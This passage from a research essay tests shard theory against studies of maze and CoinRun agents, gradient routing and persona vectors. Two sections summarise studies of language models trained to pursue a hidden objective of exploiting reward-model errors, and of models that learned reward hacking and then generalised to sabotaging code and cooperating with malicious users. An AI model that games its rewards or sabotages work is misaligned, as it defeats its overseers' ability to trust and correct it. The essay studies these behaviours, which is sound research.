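Researchers who already have a direction for some trait can check whether the training data pushed the network along it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which are steering vectors for personality traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a description of the trait in words, and subtracts the average activations without the trait from the average activations with it. Researchers can also measure how far the training texts lie along such a vector. If the texts lie farther along it than the model's own responses to the same prompts, we would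 expect training on them to strengthen the trait. Nautiyal describes a 2026 study that linked emergent misalignment to training documents that activate persona features, but the study established only a correlation.

This kind of fine-tuning involves no reward, so even a successful forecast would not meet the third criterion. Reinforcement learning needs a different calculation because the model generates its own training data. Training should strengthen the trait if responses with a high advantage lie farther along the vector than those with a low one. Suppose one response has an advantage of 1 and a position of 3 along the vector, and another has an advantage of −1 and a position of 1. Multiplying each position by its advantage and adding the results gives 3 − 1 = 2, which is positive, so training on this pair should strengthen the trait.

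### Untested links in the maze network

None of these attribution studies used the maze network. The related networks trained with other cheese regions connect the rewards as a whole to the behaviour as a whole, but the steps in between remain untested:

| Link | Possible test |
|---|---|
| From rewards to advantages | Find out which earlier rewards taught the critic to expect more reward near the cheese |
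| From advantages to cheese-seeking | Score individual moves, and compare those where the cheese and the corner lay in different directions with the rest |
| From updates to a particular computation | Add up the scores separately for the weights that feed the eleven cheese channels and for those in later layers |
| From reinforcement rather than reward prediction | Score the policy and critic parts of each update separately |
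| From an early effect to the finished network | Estimate how much of the effect survived later updates, and check the estimate by retraining over a short interval |

The third link matters most for identifying a shard. An event might increase cheese-seeking by changing parts of the network unrelated to the eleven channels. Its score would then be correct, but it would not be evidence that the event helped form the computation researchers had found.

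## Evidence from experiments that set the rewards in advance

A researcher who chooses the rewards before training can test which ones mattered by changing some of them, training again and comparing the two networks. This comparison provides the strongest evidence for traceability, because attribution without retraining only predicts its result. But changing the rewards often also changes the pictures the network sees and the routes it explores, and either could explain a difference between the networks.

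### Fifteen maze networks

Langosco and colleagues trained fifteen maze networks, one for each $n$ from 1 to 15, with the cheese on a random free square among the top-right $n$ by $n$ squares. When $n$ is 1, the cheese is always in the corner, so no reward favours going to the cheese over going to the corner. As $n$ grows, more of the rewarded moves go towards the cheese rather than the corner. If those moves produce cheese-seeking, it should be absent when $n$ is 1 and increase with $n$.

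Mini and colleagues report that networks trained with cheese only in the top-right $n$ by $n$ region, for $n$ of 1 and 2, did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 by 5 region. When Langosco and colleagues put the cheese anywhere in the maze, networks with larger training regions did better, but they still tended to go to the corner unless the training region was quite large. Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, since the corner is an imperfect guide to the cheese whenever $n$ is above 1.

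The update rule makes it less surprising. When $n$ is 2, the cheese is at most one square from the corner in either direction, so on a 40-step route, perhaps one or two moves distinguish the two goals, and the rest strengthen both.

Mini and colleagues also repeated their regression on the networks with $n$ from 3 to 15, using about 550 mazes for each. As before, a negative coefficient means that the network is less likely to seek the cheese when the distance is longer.

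| Distance | Networks with a negative coefficient | Range of coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | 13 of 13 | −2.29 to −1.21 |
| Decision square to cheese, steps | 13 of 13 | −1.61 to −0.28 |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | 9 of 13 | −0.75 to +0.15 |

The two effects that Grietzer trusted appear in every network. The one he called weak is zero in three networks and positive in one.

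The sizes of the coefficients fit shard theory less well. Under shard theory, the cheese's distance from the corner could matter because the cheese shard is more active near places where the cheese was in training. The effect should then be weaker in the networks with large regions, where those places cover much more of the maze. But the coefficient averages −1.59 for $n$ from 3 to 8 and −1.74 for $n$ from 10 to 15.

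This is a weak refutation because the coefficients are noisy. The 5 by 5 network appears in both of the team's analyses. Its coefficient for steps is −0.58 in the main analysis and −0.35 in the analysis with 550 mazes, while its coefficient for straight-line distance to the cheese goes from −0.52 to −0.75. Using a different sample of mazes reversed which of the two looked more important. Mini and colleagues warn against relying on the sizes of the coefficients.

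We also can't calculate how often each network reached the cheese from the coefficients, because the table omits the intercepts. With a coefficient of −1.4 and an intercept of 1.4, increasing the distance from 0 to 1 lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.50. With an intercept of 4, the same increase lowers it only from 0.98 to 0.93.

There was also only one network for each $n$, so a difference between two neighbouring networks could come from their random starting weights. The overall trend is more reliable, and is good evidence that the location of the rewards affects whether the finished network pursues cheese, which is part of the third criterion. It isn't evidence about any particular computation. To get such evidence, a researcher could search all fifteen networks for channels like channel 55 and test whether their influence on the mouse's moves grows with $n$.

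The comparison also confounds reward with exposure. The network with $n$ of 1 was never trained with cheese away from the corner, so it may never have learned to detect it there. A fairer control would place cheese on random squares throughout training but reward the mouse only for reaching the corner. If that network detected the cheese but didn't seek it, we could more confidently attribute cheese-seeking to the rewards.

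### Moving the coin in CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin that gives a reward of 10. An agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end generally ran past coins placed elsewhere and continued to the end.

The researchers then trained more agents, placing the coin in random positions in some levels. Doing this in 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agent missed the coin, and higher percentages helped more. With their usual 100,000 training levels, 2% is about 2,000 levels.

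Such a small number of levels can matter because some events change the network much more than others, so counting events is a poor way to judge their importance. Suppose the critic has learned to predict 9.9 near the end of a level. The advantage is about 0.1 in an ordinary level, where the agent gets 10, and about −9.9 in a level where it has run past the coin and gets nothing. If two of 100 levels are of the second kind, their advantages add up to 19.8 in absolute value, compared with 9.8 for the other 98. These numbers are invented, and Langosco and colleagues did not measure the advantages.

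An agent that ignores coins will still touch some by accident, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Even the agent trained with the coin always at the end missed coins less often than that baseline, which might suggest a weak attraction to coins. *CoinRun* (2023) makes a similar comparison over 50,000 levels. Its trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, 3.63 percentage points more than a script that randomly moved and jumped to the right. The paper notes that the trained agent may only have been better at avoiding monsters and lava.

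In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that the agent learned to find coins anywhere when they were spread over just the rightmost 20% of the level. The 5 by 5 cheese region also spans 20% of the maze grid in each direction, but the mouse missed the cheese in 28.6% of the mazes where it had to choose. One possible reason for the difference is that an agent running right will pass near most coins, whereas the mouse has to leave the path to the corner. Similar changes in the rewards may therefore influence behavior strongly in one environment and weakly in another.

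Low scores can also come from incompetence. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checks for this by testing agents on levels where the intended goal and the wrong one agree, and by scoring how well they achieve the wrong goal on levels where the two differ. The agents did well in the first test, and in the second their scores for the wrong goal were high when their scores for the intended goal were low, so most of the failures came from pursuing the wrong goal rather than from a lack of skill.

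Even complete knowledge of the rewards doesn't determine what a network learns from them. Langosco and colleagues give three examples:

- In CoinRun, the policy and the critic learned different things from the same rewards. The researchers made the end wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall. The coin made no discernible difference to the critic.
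- In a maze with a yellow diagonal line as the reward, the network could have learned to seek yellow things or diagonal lines. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time.
- In a game that rewards the agent only for opening chests, training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent usually collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although it needed only half of them.

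In the chest game, if the agent has a key shard, every reward that formed it was for opening a chest. The third criterion, traceability, therefore can't require that the rewards were for the outcome the shard favours. The CoinRun result also weakens the earlier suggestion of using the critic to check whether an edit has blinded the policy, because the critic may respond to different things from the policy even before the edit.

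### Sending updates to chosen parts of a network

Gradient routing gives the experimenter more control. Instead of changing which events occur, it determines which weights each event can change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by multiplying gradients by a mask. For an activation $h$ and a mask value $m$ between 0 and 1, the network uses

$$\tilde h = m\,h + (1-m)\,\mathrm{sg}(h)$$

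where $\mathrm{sg}$ leaves a number unchanged but stops gradients from passing back through it. The value of $\tilde h$ is always $h$, so the mask doesn't affect what the network does on that input. It only scales the update that reaches the weights behind $h$.

In the toy network from the first section, rewarding a move to the right when both the cheese and the corner were on the right raised both weights by 0.1. With a mask of 0 on the corner's contribution, the same event would raise only the cheese weight and leave the corner's influence unchanged.

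Cloud and colleagues tested the method on an agent in a 5 by 5 grid with two special squares, called Diamond and Ghost, in random places. Reaching either one ended the episode with a reward of 1. The network had two parts, called experts, and a gate $\Gamma$ between 0 and 1 that mixed their outputs:

$$\text{output} = \Gamma(s)\,E_{\text{diamond}}(s) + (1-\Gamma(s))\,E_{\text{ghost}}(s)$$

In some episodes, the training process had information about which square the agent had reached. In those episodes, the researchers updated only the expert for that square, Diamond or Ghost, and trained the gate to open for it. In all other episodes, they updated the whole network as usual. After training, they fixed the gate at 1, which removed the Ghost expert.

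The resulting agent headed for the Diamond. When the process could identify the square in 10% of cases, the agent almost never sought out the Ghost, though it would step on the Ghost if it lay on the shortest path to the Diamond. The method had some success even at 1%. Because the two squares had equal rewards, the preference for the Diamond must come from where the updates went. Turner, one of the researchers, described the network in the talk *Gradient Routing* as having "two shards, or two like little pieces".

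This experiment comes closer than the other reinforcement learning experiments covered so far to meeting all three criteria for the same part of a network. The gate varies with the situation. Removing the Ghost expert changes which square the agent seeks, and since the squares are in random places, the change can't just reflect a preference for one direction. The researchers also know which of the labelled events shaped each expert.

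The unlabelled episodes are the weakest part of this evidence. With 10% labelling, roughly nine in ten completed episodes updated both experts, so the Diamond expert could also have learned from visits to the Ghost. Cloud and colleagues propose that the labelled episodes first create useful features in one expert, and that the network then relies on those features in similar unlabelled episodes instead of learning them elsewhere. They call this absorption. The gate should help because it also scales the gradient. When $\Gamma$ is 0.9, an ordinary update is nine times as strong for the Diamond expert as for the Ghost expert.

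Absorption also occurred in their language models. They sent the updates for 20 words and word parts related to virology to a small region of a model, then deleted the region. After brief retraining, which included two virology texts, the model's prediction error was still 0.182 higher on a set of biology texts but only 0.032 higher on ordinary text. With the 20 words and word parts excluded from the measurement, the increase on the biology texts was 0.171. The region had therefore absorbed knowledge from words whose updates had not been deliberately sent there. Later variants of the method tolerate labelling errors better, but they also involve models that learn by predicting text rather than from rewards.

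These results don't show that ordinary training builds separable influences, and controls run by Cloud and colleagues suggest that it often may not. When Cloud and colleagues kept the gate but stopped routing the updates, the two experts did not reliably specialize. When they routed the updates but fixed the gate at 0.5, some specialization appeared early in training and then mostly faded. So having two experts was not enough for the network to reliably separate the two pursuits.

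However, these controls are only weak evidence against shards. Both squares earned the same reward, so a network could do well by going to whichever was nearer, and training did little to make it treat them differently. The network could also have separated the two pursuits along directions spanning both experts. A better test of the shard hypothesis would reward the Diamond more in some contexts and the Ghost more in others.

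Cloud and colleagues distinguish a capability, such as finding the shortest path to a square, from a disposition, which determines whether the agent takes that path. Each expert received the whole state, so deleting the Ghost expert may have removed the capability, the disposition or both. The objection that an edit changes the mouse's knowledge rather than its goals therefore applies here too.

### Known training in language models

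Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested whether investigators could find an objective planted in a language model. They first trained the model on documents about errors in reward models, the models that score answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited errors it had not been trained to exploit, so it had apparently learned to do whatever it expected reward models to score highly.

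Four teams who didn't know the objective then examined the model. Three of them found it, using sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. This is encouraging for attempts to find shards, but all four teams examined the same model, so we can't tell from this exercise how often they would have reported finding an objective in a model without one.

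The study only partly meets the criteria. The model exploited different errors on different kinds of request, which is some evidence of context-dependence, but the objective behind this behaviour may have been active all the time. Identifying an objective also does not show which computation causes the behaviour. The objective can be traced to the training as a whole, but both the documents and the later reinforcement contributed to it. Training one model without the documents and another without the reinforcement would help to separate their effects.

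In Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a pretrained model information about ways to hack rewards, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning, with ordinary rewards, on some of Anthropic's real coding tasks. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that the training had not directly rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage code.

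The researchers then gave the model further safety training with chat-style prompts. It behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved when working as an agent with tools. More varied safety training worked better. The rewards from the chat-style training changed the model's behaviour mainly in situations like those where they occurred, which is good behavioural evidence for the first criterion. But a utility function that took the setting into account would explain the same pattern, and behaviour alone doesn't identify a computation, so the second criterion remains open.

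The study's controls are more informative about the third criterion. Preventing the model from cheating also prevented the wider misbehaviour. When the training prompts instead presented cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the misbehaviour elsewhere largely disappeared. The rewarded act was much the same under both wordings, so what a reward strengthens seems to depend on the context in which the act occurs, which fits shard theory well. But the rewards may have strengthened something the model had already learned from text, as with the persona features in GPT-4o, rather than creating the misbehaviour from nothing.

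### Removing one kind of reward

None of the studies described here removed one kind of reinforcement event, retrained the network and checked whether only the matching influence disappeared. The maze network with $n = 1$ comes close, but its training images changed along with its rewards.

A cleaner version could use mazes that each contain either cheese or a gem on a random square, with the same reward for reaching either. The researcher would train one set of networks with both rewards, a second with the gem reward set to zero, and a third with the cheese reward set to zero. Every network would still train in both kinds of maze, so it would see both objects. For a fourth set, the researcher would remove a random half of each kind of reward, to control for the smaller number of rewards in the second and third sets.

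The test would measure how much each object changes the log-odds of moving toward it. If the full effect is 2, the predictions are:

| Rewards in training | Separate influences: cheese, gem | One influence toward any object: cheese, gem |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Cheese only | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Gem only | 0, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Half of each | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Real results would be less tidy, because the training objective that Langosco and colleagues used includes a small bonus for varied actions, which could slowly weaken gem-seeking in mazes where gems bring no reward. To check for this, the researcher could leave out the updates from the gem mazes, but then the network would have no experience of gems. Neither version is enough alone, though agreement between them would be convincing.

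To test the original question about cheese and the corner, the researcher could mask the updates from moves where the two lay in different directions, while keeping the mazes and rewards the same. If the explanation in the first section is right, the network should still be pulled toward the corner but not toward the cheese. The critic's updates would need the same mask, because they also change the shared layers.

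The removal would have to be nearly complete. In CoinRun, 2% of levels were enough to produce much of the coin-seeking, so removing 90% of the relevant events might change little. Cloud and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to keep a small language model from learning about forests and trees. Leaving the relevant stories out of training was the most effective method when they had labelled all of them, but when they had labelled only some, the model learned from the rest and gradient routing worked better.

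Several seeds are necessary because networks that differ only in their seed can turn out differently. Suppose the effect of gems varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1. With one network in each condition, the standard error of the difference is 1.4, so a true difference of 2 could easily be mistaken for chance. With ten networks in each condition, it is 0.45. Langosco and colleagues needed about 30 GPU hours for each training run, so ten seeds in four conditions would take about 1,200 GPU hours.

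Behaviour alone would not show which computation had disappeared. The same computation may be in different channels in networks trained from different seeds, so the researcher should fix a search procedure in advance rather than look for channel 55 in every network. They should then run it on all forty networks without knowing which rewards each had received. In networks trained with gem rewards, the procedure should find a component that is active in the predicted contexts and whose removal weakens gem-seeking, wherever the gem is. It should find no such component in networks trained without gem rewards, but should still find the corresponding one for cheese.
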